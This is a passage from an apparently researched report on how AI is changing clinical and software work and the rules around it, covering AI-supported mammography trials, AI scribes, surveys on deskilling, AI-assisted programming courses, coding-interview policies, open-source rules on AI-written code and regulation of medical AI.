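Breast screening is the clearest case of AI taking over part of the reading. In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to this method or one using AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

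The trial's final results came out in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row below comes from an earlier analysis, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
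| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Every 100 mammograms had needed 200 readings, and with AI they needed about 112.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises the 12 percent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the difference, 82 cases against 93, could easily be chance. The trial aimed to show that the AI method was not much worse on this measure, and it did. The evidence for a rise in cancers found at screening is stronger. But for roughly every seven extra cancers found at screening, only one fewer was diagnosed in the following two years. Some of the others were presumably slow-growing cancers that would have appeared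 later, and a few might never have caused harm.

The trial compares two teams that both include radiologists, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, offers better evidence on this because it also tested AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2 percent fewer, close enough for the researchers to count it as no worse. Humans still met to decide which of the women AI had flagged should come back for tests. If those results hold up elsewhere, the skill of spotting a possible cancer on a mammogram could become unnecessary well before the skill of deciding what to do about it.

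This second part of the work has barely changed. Radiologists still discuss doubtful cases, examine the women they call back and take tissue samples. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the share of women called back rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra work would exceed the work saved by replacing one of two readers with AI. This is a risk with badly adjusted systems, but MASAI found no significant increase in false alarms with the system it tested.

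Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. But clinics have not settled on one way to use it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, reports that one region of Denmark uses AI routinely and has cut its reading workload by about a third. The study tested several arrangements, and the main one found about 10 percent more cancers than the usual two readers. The researchers suggest that each clinic could choose an arrangement according to whether it most wants to find more cancers, call back fewer women or save time.

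This arrangement might continue after the software is replaced. The AI in MASAI was more than three years old when the final results appeared, and a newer version could produce the same kind of score and marks. Radiologists would need to learn how far to trust the new version, but they could keep working the same way. But a radiologist who reads 44 percent fewer mammograms gets less practice, and trainees lose the chance to compare their reading with a colleague's on most mammograms. The trial did not test whether radiologists became worse at reading alone.

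### Other scans

Outside breast screening, AI has mostly added tasks to the radiologist's job without removing any. Many hospitals use it to flag possible strokes or fractures so a doctor sees those scans first. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to check which alerts are true. The mammogram software of the 2000s had a similar drawback.

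AI can also report a few scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, allowed on the European market since March 2022, writes reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. According to AuntMinnie, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it on the X-rays of 1,529 Danish hospital patients and calculated that it could safely have handled 28 percent of the normal X-rays, or about 8 percent of the total. The radiologists' other work would have stayed the same.

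Writing the report may be the next task to change. Rad AI projects that its reporting software will reach 20 percent of the US market, or more than 80 million examinations a year (Imaging Technology News, *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*, 2026). Aidoc is testing AI that interprets the images and drafts a full report, in a study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in the products they describe, and Aidoc's is still investigational. If it works, radiologists will start from an AI's opinion of the whole scan instead of forming their own first.

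Radiologists have changed their skills before. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recalls that CT and MRI scanners made knowledge of the body in cross-section more important and some skills with ordinary X-rays less important. Wu thinks AI is different because it has begun to do the interpreting, while earlier machines gave radiologists more to interpret. A radiologist still has to understand a task well enough to recognise when AI has got it wrong.

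Less specialised staff might also take over reading some medical images with AI's help, roughly as Autor hopes. Gleeson, a speaker at a European radiology congress in March 2026, objected that people using AI in this way would have no national training body, exam or quality control (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026). Gleeson compared them to Britain's physician associates, who have less training than doctors and whose role has caused a bitter dispute over safety.

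### Notes and reference tools

AI has spread much faster in the paperwork and reading that doctors do around consultations. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,692 US doctors about AI early that year. O'Reilly (2026) reports in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* that 81 percent used it at work, more than double the share in 2023. Their most common use was summarising research and standards of care. They also used it to document visits and write instructions for patients leaving hospital.

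In another survey, by Wolters Kluwer, nearly three quarters of doctors used AI at least weekly, up from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Healthcare Dive. Daily use rose from 10 to 38 percent (Fierce Healthcare, *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, 2026). Nurses mostly use AI in similar ways. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 37 percent use it for records and 32 percent to look up drugs or other clinical information, but only 13 percent for help with clinical decisions. Half of the nurses who use AI said it saved them little or no time when they last used it.

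An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial from 2025, Lukac and colleagues gave 238 doctors in Los Angeles one of two scribes or none. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on each note by about 10 percent compared with no scribe, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes for only about a third of their visits, so the saving might be larger for doctors who use them at every visit.

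The effect on skill is harder to judge. Writing a note makes a doctor decide what mattered in the conversation, put events in order and commit to a likely diagnosis. Medical students learn to reason partly by writing up cases. A doctor correcting a draft can skip much of this reasoning, and may miss the absence of a symptom because the text reads well. But a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient. Scribes also encourage a new habit of stating examination findings aloud so the software can record them.

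The way doctors look things up has probably changed less than it seems. For decades, many have relied on expert summaries, such as the reference service UpToDate, instead of searching the journals themselves. An AI tool answers a question about a particular patient, which is quicker than reading a general article. But a doctor who reads only the answer learns less about the conditions the patient doesn't have, and that knowledge helps with the next case. How much this matters depends on whether the doctor forms an opinion before asking, much as the effect on programmers depended on whether they asked an assistant for explanations or for code.

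Researchers could test both worries fairly cheaply by showing doctors recorded consultations and asking them to write the notes unaided, once before they get a scribe and again a year later. Other doctors would mark the notes without knowing when each was written. A comparison group that never had a scribe would show how much the scores change anyway.

### Fear of losing skills, and measured loss

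In a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey, 77 percent of doctors and 70 percent of nurses were concerned about deskilling through over-reliance on AI (*Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*). Sixty-eight percent of patients shared this concern, though they can hardly observe whether their doctor's reasoning has got worse. The answers therefore seem to reflect a general unease about AI as well as anything clinicians have noticed at work.

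Fierce Healthcare reports that the survey defined deskilling as over-reliance that reduces both people's skills and their ability to spot bad recommendations. A doctor could worry about becoming worse at spotting bad recommendations without having lost any ability to work alone. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells reference tools as a trustworthy alternative to general chatbots.

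Measured loss of skill is much rarer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. The clinicians could still be right, because hardly anyone has tested most of the skills they are worried about. People also judge their own skill poorly in both directions, as the accountants who forgot their routine tasks and the programmers who thought AI had made them faster show.

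In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025), Chiara Natali and colleagues review which skills researchers think are most at risk, including examining patients by hand, working out which of several conditions would explain the symptoms, clinical judgement and communicating with patients. They also warn that AI can stop people from acquiring such skills, which is close to never-skilling.

These skills are much broader than spotting a growth on a screen, and no clinic routinely scores them as it does adenoma detection. Some were also declining before AI. Doctors who can order a heart scan have less reason to master the stethoscope, so a study that found weaker examination skills would have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of better scanners.

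### How fast the work is changing

Medical AI is changing some tasks within a year or two and leaving others almost untouched.

| Work | What AI has changed so far | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Boxes mark possible growths, and the doctor does the rest as before | Little change in tasks since about 2021 |
| Breast screening | One radiologist instead of two reads most mammograms, where clinics have adopted AI | Nearly five years from the start of the Swedish trial to its final results |
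| Other scans | AI flags urgent findings and reports a few normal X-rays | Gradual change over about ten years, with AI that drafts full reports now under test |
| Notes and reference | Doctors correct drafts and read AI summaries | Weekly use of AI among doctors roughly doubled in a year |

Paperwork is changing fastest. Before 2019, too, the main new skills in healthcare job adverts were electronic records and billing codes. A doctor can start using an AI scribe without changing anyone else's job, and can correct a bad note the same day. Replacing one of two mammogram readers with AI means reorganising a whole screening programme, and it takes years to find out whether the programme is missing more cancers.

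Clinics can adopt AI quickly without much change to a doctor's tasks. A clinic can install colonoscopy software in a day, but the doctor still has to steer the camera, clean and inspect the bowel, and remove any polyps. An AI scribe, however, changes what a doctor does in every consultation. The fastest change is therefore happening in work where clinics have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, and where a gradual loss of skill would be easiest to miss.

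## Rules, curricula and hiring tests

Company policies, syllabuses, exams and laws record some of what professions expect their members to know. These documents are good evidence of which skills people agree on, because somebody usually had to argue for a requirement before it became a rule. They are weaker evidence of what doctors and programmers do at work.

### How a habit becomes a rule

A norm usually starts as a habit in one workplace. An employer then makes it a policy, universities teach it, a professional body puts it in a guideline or an exam, and occasionally a regulator or legislature makes it law. Nobody seems to have measured how long each step usually takes, so the times below come from single cases and are only a rough guide.

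| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Employer policy | Anthropic relaxed its ban on job applicants using AI | About 2 months after the ban |
| University course | A US college taught AI-assisted software development in autumn 2023 | About a year after ChatGPT came out |
| Guideline | Three bodies issued advice on AI-assisted colonoscopy in 2025 | About 4 years after the first US approval |
| Certification exam | US surgeons had to pass a test of keyhole surgery | About 20 years after the method spread |
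| Regulation | US airlines had to train pilots in more manual flying | About 30 years after two-pilot crews became normal |

The later steps are slower partly because more people have to agree and mistakes last longer. A company can withdraw a bad interview policy in a week, but an exam affects what thousands of people study for years. The steps can also happen out of order. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, when therapists had barely begun to form habits for using it.

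### What university courses teach

Some universities now teach AI-assisted programming as a subject of its own. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined public materials from 23 US courses that require students to use generative AI in graded software work. Eighteen date from autumn 2025 or later. The researchers searched in March 2026 and would have missed pages that universities had already taken down, so these dates may exaggerate the growth.

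Eighteen courses published their topics:

| Topic | Courses that list it |
|---|---|
| How AI and machine learning work | 12 |
| Testing | 10 |
| Coding agents | 10 |
| Prompting | 9 |
| Debugging | 7 |
| Software design | 6 |
| Releasing software to users | 5 |
| Knowledge of a specific tool | 3 |
| Working with existing code | 2 |

The courses therefore still teach several skills that long predate AI, especially testing and debugging. They also mostly avoid tying students to one product, which is sensible given how quickly programmers have moved from one tool to the next. Only nine of the 23 name any AI tool in their public materials, and those nine name 16 tools between them.

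The most surprising gap is that only two courses list existing code. AI helped much less with older projects at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a programmer's own knowledge may be most valuable on such projects.

The courses mostly grade students on projects. Of the 14 with ordinary percentage grades, 12 include a project, typically worth half the marks, and only three include a supervised test. But programming teachers in general are moving towards supervised and oral exams, according to a 2026 survey that Geng and colleagues cite. A student may therefore have to program without AI in one course and with it in the next. Doing both would be reasonable preparation for work that needs both skills, but the courses that teach AI use differ so much that Geng and colleagues call the subject "a design space rather than a standardized curriculum". The official guidance for US software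 engineering degrees still dates from 2014.

### Coding interviews

Software companies have long tested applicants by asking them to write short programs on their own. AI can now write those programs, so employers have to decide whether an applicant who uses it is cheating or showing a skill the job requires.

The design software company Canva treats AI use as a skill, and now expects applicants for many engineering jobs to use it in interviews. Newton, in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*, explains that AI tools could answer the company's old questions on algorithms and data structures in seconds. Canva now sets vaguer problems, such as building a system to manage take-offs and landings at a busy airport. Applicants with little experience of AI often struggled because they could not guide it well or recognise its weaker suggestions. Some of Canva's engineers worried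 that the company was abandoning computer science fundamentals. Newton replies that applicants must still understand the code and take full responsibility for it, but gives no figures on how well the new interviews predict performance.

Other employers have changed only part of the process. Meta replaced one of its two traditional coding rounds with an hour in which applicants can use AI, according to nocode.tech's *Meta now allows AI in coding interviews*. TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews* quotes Meta as saying that this is closer to the real job and makes cheating with AI less effective. Google is trying something similar for junior and mid-level jobs on some US teams, according to Exponent's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)*. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, expects applicants to use AI in some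 coding interviews and bans it in the others unless it says otherwise.

Many employers still ban AI from interviews completely. In a survey by CoderPad, a company that sells interview software, 34 percent of hiring leaders did not allow AI in interviews and assessments (cited in Demir, 2026, *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*). The trading firm Jane Street is somewhere between a ban and full permission. Most of its engineers use language models every day, but its November 2026 announcement of its new approach is titled *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*.

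None of these arrangements has been tested for long, and some have already changed. In May 2025 Anthropic barred applicants from using AI, but it had relaxed the rule by July (Burleigh, 2025, *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*). Applicants could then use Claude to polish applications they had drafted themselves, but they still needed permission to use it in live interviews. Anthropic plans to review the rule regularly as AI improves, and Newton expects that Canva's format may need to change within six months.

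Anthropic has also had trouble keeping one of its tests useful. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test for performance engineers, who make software run faster. More than 1,000 people have taken it since early 2024. Anthropic has revised it three times because Claude kept catching up with the applicants, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*. Earlier models beat more than half of the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best within the two-hour limit. The latest version has unusual constraints inspired by programming puzzles. It may still identify good engineers, but it seems further from the work they would do.

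Felix Rieseberg, a manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026).

*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's revised guidelines for engineers it already employs emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. A rule about results should outlast a rule about using AI, because it will still make sense when the tools change. But it gives engineers less guidance on what they need to learn.

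### Open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and often accept changes from strangers, so they have had to write explicit rules about AI. These are the rules that several large projects adopted between 2024 and 2026:

| Project | Rule on AI-written code |
|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | Banned |
| QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another | Banned |
| NetBSD, an operating system | Banned without written approval in advance |
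| Fedora, another version of Linux | Allowed if the contributor takes responsibility for it |
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Allowed if the contributor has reviewed it and can answer questions about it |
| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux system | Allowed if a person signs for it, with a note naming the AI tool |

The projects that ban AI-written code are mainly worried about copyright. A contributor normally has to confirm the right to submit the code, which is hard to do if a model may have copied it. Gentoo also objected to the quality of AI's work and to AI's social and environmental harm. Better models could remove the objection to quality, but not the one about copyright.

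Zig, the language Sumner first wrote Bun in, also bans AI-written contributions. Bun's main way of working would therefore break Zig's rules for any programmer who moved between the two projects.

Some projects have tightened their rules quickly. In August 2025, Ghostty, a program that Hashimoto created for typing commands to a computer, began requiring contributors to disclose AI use. About five months later, it restricted AI-assisted changes from outsiders to problems that its maintainers had already agreed to fix. Disclosure had not solved the problem of maintainers having to spend time reading poor submissions.

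### What medical educators and boards ask of doctors

Doctors still take licensing exams without AI, even though AI can pass them. AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* reports that OpenEvidence, an AI application many doctors use, scored 100 percent on the US licensing exam. In a later pilot study, it correctly answered only about a third of questions on complex and specialist cases, so the perfect score doesn't mean it could replace a doctor. Software employers often drop a test once AI can pass it because they want to see how people work with AI. Licensing boards have good reason to keep theirs because doctors need some knowledge when AI is wrong or unavailable.

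The boards' advice on AI is mostly about responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. The physicians Parsons and Rodman go further, arguing that doctors must keep this responsibility however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)). They think AI cannot take over weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk or taking responsibility for the outcome. Better AI could weaken the claim about weighing circumstances, but the other two depend more on whom society is willing to hold responsible.

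In AAMCNews' *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says he would no longer make students memorise the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs, or the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions that helps cells release energy. They would still need to know to ask a breathless patient about swollen legs. Wachter also thinks they must remain expert at diagnosis, "at least for now".

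Wachter wants students to learn to write notes before they get an AI scribe, and to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia, advises students to think before they check AI. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. At the University of Virginia, students in a foundational clinical course use AI alongside traditional resources to work out possible diagnoses and treatments, according to UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026).

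These ideas are consistent with the experiments in which hints did less harm to learning than ready-made answers. But most are individual teachers' methods or proposals, so two students who graduate in the same year could have had quite different training in AI.

### What hospitals have done

Hospitals' AI policies seem to focus more on which tools staff may use than on which skills they must keep. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, 51 percent of those who knew about their organisation's AI policies knew of a list of approved and banned tools. Only 35 percent knew of guidelines for checking AI's output, and 22 percent said there were policies dividing responsibilities between clinicians and AI. According to *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care* in Becker's Hospital Review, formal training often lags behind the installation of new tools.

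By October 2026, some hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement, according to Diaz (2026) in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, a US hospital system, reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Reviewing tools protects trainees from bad software, but even a good tool can deprive them of practice.

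Regular practice without AI would deal with that problem more directly, but still seems to be mostly a proposal. Wachter suggests turning AI off occasionally, or having it ask for the doctor's opinion before giving its own. Eric Poon of Duke Health described the present mood at a conference in New York: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner). In England, the pharmacist Khozam (2026) argues in *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling* that health service planners should ask whether staff can work safely without AI as well as with it.

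Turning AI off during real examinations could harm patients if doctors miss something the AI would have caught. Hospitals could avoid this by having doctors practise on old cases with known answers, much as pilots practise in simulators. That would work well for scans and written records, but less well for examining a patient or guiding a camera.

### Three guidelines on AI-assisted colonoscopy

Professional bodies disagree on whether doctors should use colonoscopy AI, although it is among the best-tested kinds of medical AI. Three expert panels issued advice in 2025 after reviewing largely the same trials.

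| Panel | Advice on routine use |
|---|---|
| *BMJ* Rapid Recommendations | Weakly against |
| American Gastroenterological Association | Neither for nor against |
| European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy | Weakly in favour |

All three panels accepted that the software helps doctors find more adenomas. The trials were too short to show whether it prevents cancer, so the panels relied on computer modelling. The model behind the *BMJ* advice predicted about 11 fewer cancers and 2 fewer deaths per 10,000 people over ten years, along with roughly 600 extra follow-up colonoscopies, or more than 50 for each cancer prevented.

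The *BMJ* panel thought that most well-informed patients would turn down this trade. The European society thought the possible reduction in cancer was worth the extra procedures, and the American association thought the balance was too uncertain to judge. They disagree largely about how to value a small benefit, so more accurate software might not settle the disagreement, and software that found a greater number of tiny, harmless growths could make it worse.

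A trial that counted cancers would help, but it would take about ten years, and hospitals would probably have replaced the software several times by then. The panels also reached their conclusions before the Polish study came out, so they could not consider its evidence of possible deskilling.

### Approving software that keeps changing

Medical device rules were originally designed for products that would change little after approval. A company that made a significant change to its software had to apply again, which discouraged frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed an alternative in 2019. Congress made it law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance two years later.

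A company can now submit a plan for future changes with its original application to the FDA. The plan lists the changes, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The European Union's AI Act also allows for changes that the maker specified in advance.

These rules, a bit like the official standards for programming languages, give companies a reason to keep the way doctors work stable while improving their tools. A company could plan to retrain its colonoscopy software to miss fewer growths, but it would normally need a new application if it wanted the software to start deciding which growths to remove.

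Some AI that advises doctors falls outside this system. A 2016 US law exempts certain software if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and generally denied it to software that gives a single recommendation. It relaxed that position in January 2026. The law relies on doctors knowing enough to review the advice, but it has no way to ensure that they do.

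### Prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a one-year trial that lets AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system, from a company called Doctronic, covers about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as strong painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the AI can act alone. Utah can run the trial because a state law lets officials suspend some rules for companies testing AI.

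The trial covers only renewals, so a doctor or another prescriber has already chosen the drug, and renewing a prescription is one of the easier things doctors do. But it required a licence until now, and Utah changed that with only a temporary exemption. Most hospital leaders seem much more cautious. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a November 2025 survey in which they preferred AI that supports clinicians to AI that works independently.

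### Whether rules lag behind or hold people in place

Some rules and guidelines describe an older way of working. The official guidance for software engineering degrees is several years older than GitHub Copilot. US rules from the 1990s require doctors who read mammograms to read at least 960 every two years, so that they get enough practice. The rules count mammograms that AI has marked the same as those it hasn't, so a radiologist could meet the requirement for years without reading any unaided.

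Other rules keep people involved however good AI becomes, because they specify who is responsible rather than how to do the job. The Linux kernel project requires a person to sign for each change, and US public insurance schemes pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

Both readings are therefore right, but about different rules. The rules most likely to last are a problem for the forecast because they specify the least about what people must know. For example, a maintainer can sign a change whether they studied every line or barely glanced at it.

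LLVM's rule looks more promising because contributors must be able to answer questions about their code. The rule should still make sense after several generations of AI, and reviewers can check whether contributors understand their work by asking them. Hospitals could do something similar by having doctors explain a sample of the AI-assisted diagnoses they approve. But this works only if somebody has time to ask, and the company that doubled its pull requests could not keep up with reviewing them.
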